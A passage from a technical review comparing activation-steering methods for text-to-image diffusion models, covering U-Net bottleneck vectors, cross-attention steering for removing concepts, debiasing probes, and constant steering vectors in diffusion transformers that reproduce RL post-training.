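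The experiments are better evidence. SAFREE, a 2024 method by Yoon and colleagues, removes unwanted concepts from the text embedding. The table compares SAFREE with CASteer (including its optional rule) in Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID here measures how much the pictures differ from the unedited model's.

| Test | SAFREE | CASteer |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to "Snoopy" after removing Snoopy | 54.7 | 48.5 |
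| FID of Mickey Mouse pictures after removing Snoopy | 72.8 | 89.6 |
| FID of dog pictures after removing Snoopy | 70.9 | 31.8 |
| Van Gogh's style still recognised after removal | 35% | 25% |
| Kelly McKernan's style still recognised after removal | 40% | 5% |

CASteer removed more of the target concept than SAFREE in every case. It also did less damage to unrelated pictures, but more to pictures of Mickey Mouse, a similar cartoon character. According to the paper's text, SAFREE changed all the other concepts more, but the paper's figures for Mickey and SpongeBob contradict this.

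A further test changed only where the steering was applied. Steering the keys and values, which are computed directly from the text, lowered the similarity to "Snoopy" from 74.3 to 62.8. Steering the attention outputs at the same setting lowered it to 48.7. Steering after the text and image are combined therefore seems to work better for removing a character than steering before.

### How does the bottleneck compare?

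No published study seems to have tested a bottleneck vector, a text direction and a cross-attention vector in the same model at matched strengths. Ezra and colleagues and Chiu and colleagues left bottleneck methods out of their tables. Baumann and colleagues include Asyrp in theirs but list only features, not scores. (They put its extra cost per picture at about zero, which leaves out Asyrp's second pass of the U-Net.)

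There are two indirect comparisons. In Li and colleagues' debiasing test, bottleneck vectors mostly did better than UCE, which edits the cross-attention weights. Gaintseva and colleagues tested CASteer on unsafe content with the same model and prompts as Li and colleagues. CASteer reduced the share of flagged pictures by nearly half, from 49 to 26 per cent, while the bottleneck vectors had reduced it by about a third. However, the unedited model's share differed between the two studies, so the two groups didn't measure it in quite the same way. CASteer also averaged vectors for seven kinds of unsafe content, while Li and colleagues used two, so the gap may not be due to where the vectors were added.

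The practical differences are clearer than the differences in quality.

| Method | Control of strength | Extra work per picture | Preparation for one attribute | Works without text input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | No | None | None | No |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | Slight, around the new word | A second run | None | No |
| SEGA, FreeSliders | Yes | Extra passes at each step | One or two phrases | No |
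| Text direction | Yes | None | Pairs of phrases, sometimes training | No |
| Concept Sliders | Yes | Almost none | Phrases and 20 to 55 minutes of training | No |
| CASteer | Yes | Little or none | 50 to 210 prompt pairs | No |
| Bottleneck vector | Yes | None, or a second pass with Asyrp's rule | Labelled pictures, phrases, or neither | Yes |

The last column is the strongest argument for steering at the bottleneck. A model that generates only faces has no prompt to change, but PCA or the Jacobian can find directions in its bottleneck without any text. The bottleneck also has an advantage for attributes that are hard to put into words, since every text-side method starts from a phrase. A Stable Diffusion user who wants an older face has less reason to choose it, because a text direction is just as continuous and requires nothing extra.

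All the vector methods allow several edits at once, with some loss. Baumann and colleagues add their text directions together and can apply them at a different strength to each person in the picture. CASteer averages the vectors for related concepts and makes the vectors for unrelated concepts perpendicular. Removing Snoopy and nudity together worked nearly as well as removing each alone, but it changed other pictures more. For example, the FID for dogs rose from 32 to 52. Li and colleagues also lost image quality as they added vectors at the bottleneck. Wu and Summa avoid this by steering only style, and say that controlling several attributes independently would need separate codes.

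Debiasing experiments could include a very simple baseline that adds "male" to half of the prompts and "female" to the other half. Zaleska and colleagues' main table does not include it. Steering would still be useful when a prompt's other words override the added one, but without the baseline it is unclear how often that happens.

### Does a prompted attribute look the same inside?

Text-side methods learn from prompts that name an attribute, but debiasing deals with attributes that the prompt leaves open. Zaleska and colleagues tested whether the network represents an attribute the same way in both cases. They generated pictures from "a photo of a person" and used CLIP to find those that showed, for example, a man. They then trained a linear probe to tell the activations for these pictures from the activations for pictures generated from "a photo of a man", a task on which chance accuracy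 is 50 per cent.

| Attribute | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 70% | 62% |
| Woman | 73% | 71% |
| Older | 84% | 69% |
| Younger | 83% | 89% |
| Dark hair | 93% | 89% |
| Light hair | 89% | 80% |
| Happy | 80% | 79% |
| Sad | 74% | 57% |

Zaleska and colleagues conclude that the network uses different mechanisms for prompted and unprompted attributes. The probes show that the activations differ, but a difference in mechanism is only one possible cause. The word "man" changes the cross-attention at every step, so a probe might detect the wording itself. The pictures may also differ in content. The prompt "a younger person" might produce a child, while a young person generated without that wording may be 25. Training probes to distinguish two phrases with the same meaning, such as "a photo of a man" and "a picture of a man", would be a useful control.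 If they reached similar accuracy, the original result would be weak evidence about how the model determines attributes.

The lowest score, 57 per cent, is also hard to interpret without the sample size. It would be within the range of chance with 100 test pictures but clearly above it with 1,000.

Vectors from unprompted and prompted pictures worked about equally well for steering. With the same layers, strength and starting step, the fairness discrepancy for gender was 0.089 with the unprompted vectors and 0.087 with the prompted ones. The unprompted vectors changed the pictures less, with a CLIP similarity to the originals of 0.883, compared with 0.850 for the prompted vectors.

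This is consistent with the probe result. Suppose the first of two coordinates represents gender and the second represents whether the prompt named it. Pictures of men and women lie at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ when the prompt doesn't name gender, and at $(1,3)$ and $(-1,3)$ when it does. A probe can separate prompted from unprompted pictures perfectly by the second coordinate. But the difference between men and women is $(2,0)$ in both cases, so prompted and unprompted pictures give the same steering vector.

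Equal debiasing doesn't prove that the real vectors are the same, either, because fairness discrepancy depends only on how many men and women appear, and two quite different directions could produce the same count. Zaleska and colleagues don't report the cosine between the two vectors at each layer, which would directly show how similar their directions are.

In practice, prompts seem to be a good enough source of vectors, even for attributes that the user's prompt leaves open. Zaleska and colleagues' main result for gender matches the run with prompted vectors on every measure, although they present their method as based on unprompted choices.

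## Does the method carry over to diffusion transformers?

Most leading text-to-image models now use a diffusion transformer instead of a U-Net. A diffusion transformer keeps the same number of positions and channels from the first block to the last and usually has no bottleneck or long skip connections, but it still generates the image over many denoising steps. A steering difficulty that appears in both kinds of model therefore probably comes from denoising in steps, while one that appears only in U-Nets probably comes from their architecture. The comparison is imperfect because the newer models also differ in size, training data and text encoder.

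### Image and text tokens in one network

A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into small patches and turns each patch into a token, a vector of fixed length. *Latent Space Editing in Transformer-Based Flow Matching* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a model that turns a 32 × 32 latent into 256 tokens of 1,024 numbers each, plus one token for the step number. Every block computes an update and adds it to the tokens, so the tokens form a running sum like the residual stream of a language model.

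*i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that diffusion transformers differ in how they bring in the prompt. Some use cross-attention, as U-Nets do. Single-stream models put image and text tokens into one sequence and process both with the same weights. Dual-stream models have separate weights for image and text, but every token can attend to every other (joint attention). FLUX.1 has 19 dual-stream blocks followed by 38 single-stream ones, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) has 24 dual-stream blocks.

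An experimenter can add a vector to the text tokens, the image tokens or both, after any block, or to the attention output before the block adds it to the running sum. In many models, the experimenter can also add a vector to the pooled text embedding, a single vector that summarises the prompt and helps scale and shift the activations in every block. Zeng and colleagues found that this kind of conditioning brought little benefit and left it out of their model, i1.

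### Removing concepts through the text tokens

*SHIFT*, which Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov published in April 2026, steers the text tokens of FLUX.1 to remove a concept:

1. Write pairs of prompts such as "a girl on a beach" and "a girl on a beach, nudity". Nudity takes 135 pairs and a character such as Snoopy takes 20.
2. Run each pair from the same noise and record the text tokens after all 19 dual-stream blocks at the first denoising step.
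3. Average the differences and scale them to length 1, separately for each of the 512 token positions.
4. When generating, subtract these directions from the text tokens, then restore each token to its previous length.

The method also steers the pooled text embedding. In the blocks, the steering strength rises with the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the concept, and with a linear classifier's confidence that the activations still contain the concept. Because each position has its own direction, one concept takes about 30 million numbers.

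Konovalova and colleagues justify steering after the block with a short calculation. Let $X^-$ and $X^+$ be the text tokens entering a block without and with the feature to be added, and let $R^-$ and $R^+$ be the block's updates. Steering only the update gives $X^-+R^+$, which differs from the target $X^++R^+$ by $X^+-X^-$. Adding the full difference, $(X^++R^+)-(X^-+R^-)$, after the block gives the target exactly.

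This holds for one block, but SHIFT steers 19. Once the first edit has reached the target, the next block's output should already be close to its own target, and adding the full difference again overshoots. The experiments support the site better than the calculation does. Steering the attention output left 97 detections of exposed body parts at an FID of 34.5, while steering the block output left 85 at an FID of 32.3. (The paper gives the FID of one attention-output setting as 33.9 in one table and 68.7 in another, so the difference in image quality is less certain.)

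On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce unsafe pictures, the full method reduced detections from 612 to 105 in FLUX.1 schnell, a distilled version that needs only four steps. The best competing method left 342 detections. The FID on ordinary captions hardly changed (31.6 to 31.9). In FLUX.1 dev, which takes 28 steps, detections fell from 605 to 152, but Unified Concept Editing was close behind with 173.

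Small features were much harder to remove. At the highest strength tested, the share of pictures with a smile fell only from 72 to 47 per cent. The LPIPS distance outside the target region at that strength averaged 0.54 across smiles, hats and glasses, so much of the rest of the picture changed too. Steering the text tokens evidently doesn't give the local control over faces that some bottleneck methods achieve.

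The directions also transfer between versions of the model. Steering dev with vectors from schnell left 156 detections, almost the same number as with dev's own vectors. For nudity, the two models' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.25 for a different concept. Konovalova and colleagues describe this as transfer from a distilled model to a non-distilled one, although dev is itself distilled to work without a second guidance pass. CASteer showed similar transfer in U-Nets.

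### Reproducing reinforcement learning with constant vectors

Developers often improve a trained image generator with reinforcement learning (RL). They generate pictures, give each one a reward, for instance for legible text, and adjust the weights to raise the reward. Meral, Oktay and colleagues asked in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (November 2026) how much of the improvement a set of constant vectors can reproduce in the original model.

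The method adds one vector to every token after each block. The vector depends only on the block, the stream (image or text), the guidance pass and whether denoising is in its first or second half. In SD3.5-M this comes to 47 block outputs × 1,536 channels × 2 passes × 2 halves, or 288,768 numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the RL-trained LoRA.

These models learn by flow matching, a relative of the noise prediction described earlier. The noisy latent is $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$, with $t$ running from 1 (noise) to 0, and the network predicts the velocity $\epsilon-x_0$. Meral and colleagues fit the vectors $s$ so that the steered original model predicts the same velocity as the RL-tuned one:

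$$\min_s\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_{\theta,s}(x_t,t,y)-v_{\text{RL}}(x_t,t,y)\big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $y$ is the prompt, or the empty prompt in the second guidance pass. The fit never uses the reward. A baseline adds the average change that RL makes to the activations.

| Model | Reward | Share of RL gain, average change | Share of RL gain, fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | Human preference (PickScore) | 61% | 91% |
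| SD3.5-M | Legible text | 22% | 94% |
| SD3.5-M | Correct objects (GenEval) | 12% | 96% |
| FLUX.1 dev | Human preference (PickScore) | 65% | 90% |
| FLUX.1 dev | Human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79% | 96% |

A sixth image model, trained for PickScore without a penalty for departing from the original, reached 95 per cent. When Meral and colleagues trained only the vectors with RL, starting from zero, the gains were slightly larger than those of the RL-tuned models (104 per cent as large for PickScore and 105 per cent for legible text). The fitted vectors also reproduced side effects. For PickScore, RL cut a measure of colour variation to 55 per cent of its original value, and the fitted vectors cut it to 54 per cent.

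The gap between the last two columns shows how much the choice of direction matters. For legible text, the part of the fitted vectors perpendicular to the mean difference kept 96 per cent of their gain, so scaling up the mean difference would not have been enough. A mean difference that fails to steer a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer can't be steered, in a transformer or a U-Net.

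Constant vectors did less well at teaching FLUX.1 dev new faces. For six invented people, they achieved 68 to 83 per cent of the improvement in face similarity that fine-tuning gave, while a LoRA with the same number of weights achieved 81 to 91 per cent. This fits Meral and colleagues' hypothesis that RL mainly steers a model towards things it can already do.

### How one vector can write different words

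The same vectors help SD3.5-M write whatever text the prompt asks for, although they contain no information about the prompt. Joint attention provides one way for this to happen. Suppose an image token with query $q$ gives a share $m$ of its attention to the text tokens. If a vector shifts all text keys by $\delta$, the share becomes $m'$, where

$$\frac{m'}{1-m'}=\frac{m}{1-m}\;e^{\,q\cdot\delta/\sqrt d}.$$

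Take two patches that each give 20 per cent of their attention to the text. If the exponential is 2 for one patch and ½ for the other, their shares become 33 and 11 per cent. The same shift makes one patch draw more on the prompt and the other less. With cross-attention, image tokens attend only to text, so a shift shared by all keys cancels in the softmax. (Normalisation before the attention makes real shifts differ somewhat between tokens.)

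Meral and colleagues tested this route by making the image tokens attend to the original model's text keys and values while leaving the rest of the steering in place. With this change, only 21 per cent of the vectors' gain in legible text remained, and 11 per cent of the gain in PickScore.

Early blocks matter most in both studies. In SD3.5-M, the vectors in the first 16 of 24 blocks produced 99 per cent of the full set's gain in legible text. SHIFT worked best in the first seven of FLUX.1's dual-stream blocks and had almost no effect in the last seven. Neither result points to a special middle layer like the U-Net's bottleneck.

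### Does the vector need to change from step to step?

Konovalova and colleagues conclude that directions stay stable across denoising steps, because one vector from the first step removes Snoopy as effectively as separate vectors for each step. The table shows CLIP similarity to "Snoopy" in FLUX.1 schnell, where lower values mean better removal.

| Steering | Similarity to "Snoopy" |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0 |
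| Pooled text embedding only | 26.5 |
| Text tokens in the last two steps | 26.5 |
| Text tokens in the first two steps | 18.8 |
| Text tokens in all four steps, one vector | 18.7 |
| Text tokens in all four steps, separate vectors | 18.7 |

The last four rows apparently include the pooled text embedding, which alone accounts for the whole effect in the third row. Steering the text tokens in the last two steps therefore achieved nothing, so it can't matter which vector those steps receive, and the experiment compares only the vectors of the first two steps. The directions do change, and they are least similar to the first-step direction at the third or fourth step. Konovalova and colleagues explain in an appendix that the text tokens have largely stopped influencing the picture by then. In dev, the first-step vector worked over 28 steps, but they report no comparison with separate vectors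 there.

Meral and colleagues varied the number of vectors by dividing the 40 denoising steps of SD3.5-M into equal bins and using one vector per bin. The RL-tuned model gained 1.61 PickScore points in this test.

| Bins of steps | Gain, same vectors in both guidance passes | Gain, separate vectors for each pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 1.20 | – |

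More bins brought no clear benefit. A single bin was clearly enough to get most of the gain, though the test could have missed a small advantage from using more, because those fits had fewer training examples per vector. Using separate vectors for the two guidance passes helped more. Guidance largely cancels a change made equally in both passes, as it does in U-Nets, so the architecture doesn't cause this problem.

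A single vector was enough, even though RL's effect on the activations changes over the run. For PickScore, the average change RL made in the first five steps had a cosine similarity of only 0.09 with the average change in the last five. The late steps also contributed little here. For legible text, using only the early half of the vectors produced a gain of 0.309 and using only the late half produced 0.044, compared with 0.325 for both.

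Both studies therefore support using one vector, but neither shows that its meaning stays constant across steps. SHIFT takes its vector from the first step, so it suits the steps that matter for removing an object. Meral and colleagues fit theirs to all noise levels at once, so it can be a compromise between them. Neither method guarantees a good vector for fine texture, which the model determines late in the run. In U-Nets, too, a vector averaged over steps worked for smiles, while one taken from the end of the run failed when applied in the first half.

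Growing activations could also weaken a fixed vector's effect late in the run. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) reports that the largest activations in FLUX.1 grow steadily as the noise falls. This could contribute to SHIFT's weak effect at late steps, but it explains Meral and colleagues' result less well, because their fit could have lengthened the late vectors.

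Changing the number of steps is easier than with Asyrp. A flow-matching step of size $\Delta t$ moves the latent by $-\Delta t\,v$, so the total effect of a constant shift should hardly depend on the number of steps, as with the ordinary DDIM rule. As expected, vectors fitted at 40 steps recovered at least 90 per cent of the PickScore gain at 20 and 28 steps without rescaling.

### Transformers with long skip connections

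A transformer without long skip connections has no path around a vector added to all tokens, so the U-Net's mismatch between edited and unedited features can't arise. In a dual-stream model, adding the vector only to the text tokens still allows a partial bypass, because the image tokens pass that block unedited. From the next block on, joint attention lets the edit affect the image tokens within the same denoising step.

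*All are Worth Words* (Bao, Nie and colleagues, 2022) introduced U-ViT, a transformer of constant width with long skip connections. It concatenates the tokens $s$ from an early block with the tokens $h$ in a late one and applies a learned matrix, which amounts to $Ah+Bs$, the toy decoder from the discussion of U-Nets. Adding $s$ directly to $h$ brought no benefit, because $h$ is a running sum that already contains $s$. U-ViT has the U-Net's bypass without its bottleneck, so it is useful for testing their effects separately.

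Hu and colleagues have carried out part of this test by adding mean-difference vectors to a U-ViT trained on faces. Adding the vectors in the middle layer often changed unrelated features or damaged the picture. Adding them at the network's input could produce a smile or change gender, and several edits could be combined. Timing mattered here too. Steering the first 30 to 50 of 100 steps worked well, but steering all 100 left nothing of the original picture, and steering 20 steps spread evenly over the run did not easily change the attribute.

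They attribute the middle layer's failure to the lack of spatial compression. This is doubtful as a general explanation, because SHIFT and the RL study both steer uncompressed layers successfully. The long skip connections could be the cause instead. A vector added at the input affects both the main path and the skip connections, while one added in the middle misses the features that the skip connections carry. The vector's size could also be the cause. The middle layer has 64 times as many entries as the input, and Hu and colleagues found directions of that size unstable. Using one vector for all tokens, as Meral and colleagues do, would reduce the vector from 263,168 numbers to 1,024.

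A cleaner test would be to train the same transformer with and without long skip connections and steer the middle block of both. If the bypass is the obstacle, the same vector should work better in the version without them. Zeng and colleagues have trained such pairs at five widths and found that long skip connections consistently improved dual-stream models. *Efficient Scaling of Diffusion Transformers for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) also reports that they matter in a text-to-image U-ViT. *Exploring the Design Factors of Pixel-space Diffusion* describes a transformer that could be used to test compression, because it narrows its channels in the middle but keeps every token. If steering its middle block worked better than steering the middle of a U-ViT, that would suggest a narrow layer helps even without a coarser grid.
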